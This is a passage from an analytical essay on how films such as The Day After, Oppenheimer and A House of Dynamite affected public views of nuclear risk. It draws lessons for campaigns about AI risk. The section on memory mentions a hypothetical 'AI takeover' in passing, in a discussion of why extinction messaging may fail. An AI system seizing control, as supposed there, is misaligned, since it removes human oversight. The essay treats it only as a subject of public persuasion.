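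By 18 November Reagan sounded less impressed. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and wrote that the administration would use it to show "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". George Shultz, the secretary of state, was due to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast. This may have helped produce the rally behind Reagan that Crossen and colleagues found.

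The same entry, in which Reagan dismissed the film, contains two other possible reasons for a change of policy. He had just received a briefing on the plans for a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He had also talked to Shultz about opening channels to the Soviets, because he thought they were so afraid of an attack that someone should tell them America had no intention of making one. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but these other influences make it poor evidence that the film changed what he did.

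Just Security's *Could "A House of Dynamite" Spark a Public Rethink of Nuclear Risk?* (2025) nevertheless credits the film with political consequences, noting that Reagan went on to negotiate arms treaties with the Soviet Union. The first was signed in December 1987, more than four years after the screening and nearly three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Without Gorbachev, Reagan might have had no Soviet leader willing to sign a treaty, even though the film had left him depressed.

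### *Oppenheimer* and *A House of Dynamite*

Researchers have studied the effects of the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* more carefully. Etienne and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Italians before its release and 1,095 afterward, of whom 214 had seen it. The viewers were younger, more educated and more often male than the rest, so the researchers adjusted for these and other differences.

Viewers were 4–8% more supportive of arms control negotiations. The film had no reliable effect on their views about developing more nuclear weapons, using them, or removing the American ones in Italy. Even the result on negotiations is uncertain. It was statistically significant in only 51 of 90 versions of one type of analysis. People who planned to see the film also sometimes differed from those who didn't, which suggests that either the publicity had an effect or the adjustments hadn't removed all the differences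 between the groups.

*A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials during the 18 minutes before a nuclear missile hits Chicago. Research on its effects so far covers only the trailer. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, describes a test by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, in which 1,000 Americans watched the two-minute trailer and 1,000 watched something unrelated. Among those who saw the trailer, 44.9% said nuclear weapons keep us safe and 68.8% said reducing nuclear risks was important to them personally. Kimball says the other group was less likely to consider the issue personally important and more likely to think the weapons kept them safe, but doesn't give percentages for that group. With groups of this size, a gap of four or five points would be statistically significant but fairly small.

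Kimball, who has worked in the field for 35 years, is sure that the whole film will affect people more strongly, but nobody seems to have tested this. Just Security reports that online searches about nuclear weapons rose in the film's first week on Netflix and then fell quickly. Searches for the American missile defence system also reached their highest level in at least five years. That system fails to stop the missile in the film, and Just Security thinks some viewers may conclude that America should spend more on missile defence. Kimball concludes instead that missile defence is unreliable and encourages adversaries to build more missiles. The film doesn't recommend either policy, so frightened viewers can support whichever one they already prefer.

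### Whether people need to remember a bombed city

Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Schofield and Pavelchak, count *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public. This seems to conflict with their view that talk of extinction doesn't work for AI. They reply that people could imagine nuclear war because it resembled something they knew. Two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks, and schoolchildren saw the pictures. In 1983 millions of people also still remembered the firebombing of other cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has memories of an AI takeover.

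Their explanation has some support. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, produced one of the largest antinuclear campaigns of the 1950s, a petition with about 30 million signatures. Western Europe, where many cities had been bombed, had huge protests in the early 1980s. Young people today have less to remember, and NTI says they know about nuclear risks but don't feel the urgency. In a 2019 poll it cites, nuclear disarmament wasn't among young adults' top twelve concerns. But they have also grown up without the Cold War, which could explain their lack of urgency just as well.

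In the United States, the timing of public concern fits poorly with the idea that memory of the war drove it. Memories of bombed cities were freshest in the late 1940s, when the scientists' campaign failed and the public came to support the hydrogen bomb. Attention collapsed after 1963, when most adults could still remember the war, and revived around 1980, when fewer could. By 1983 roughly two-thirds of Americans were too young to remember the war, and most of those who remembered it had seen the bombing of cities in newsreels. Memory may make a danger easier to picture, but it doesn't determine when people will act or which remedy they will choose.

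The campaign against fallout is the clearest counterexample. Strontium-90 was invisible, and few Americans had heard of it before the 1950s. They had no similar disaster to remember, but they could understand that it was in the milk. Even in Japan, which had Hiroshima to remember, the great petition began only in 1954, after fallout from an American test contaminated a fishing boat, killed one of its crew and made people afraid to eat tuna. American censorship during the occupation had limited discussion of the bombings, which may partly explain the delay. But if a new, local incident finally moved people, AI campaigners may need a smaller accident that people can recognise as a danger to themselves, and a remedy ready when it happens, rather than a public that remembers a catastrophe.
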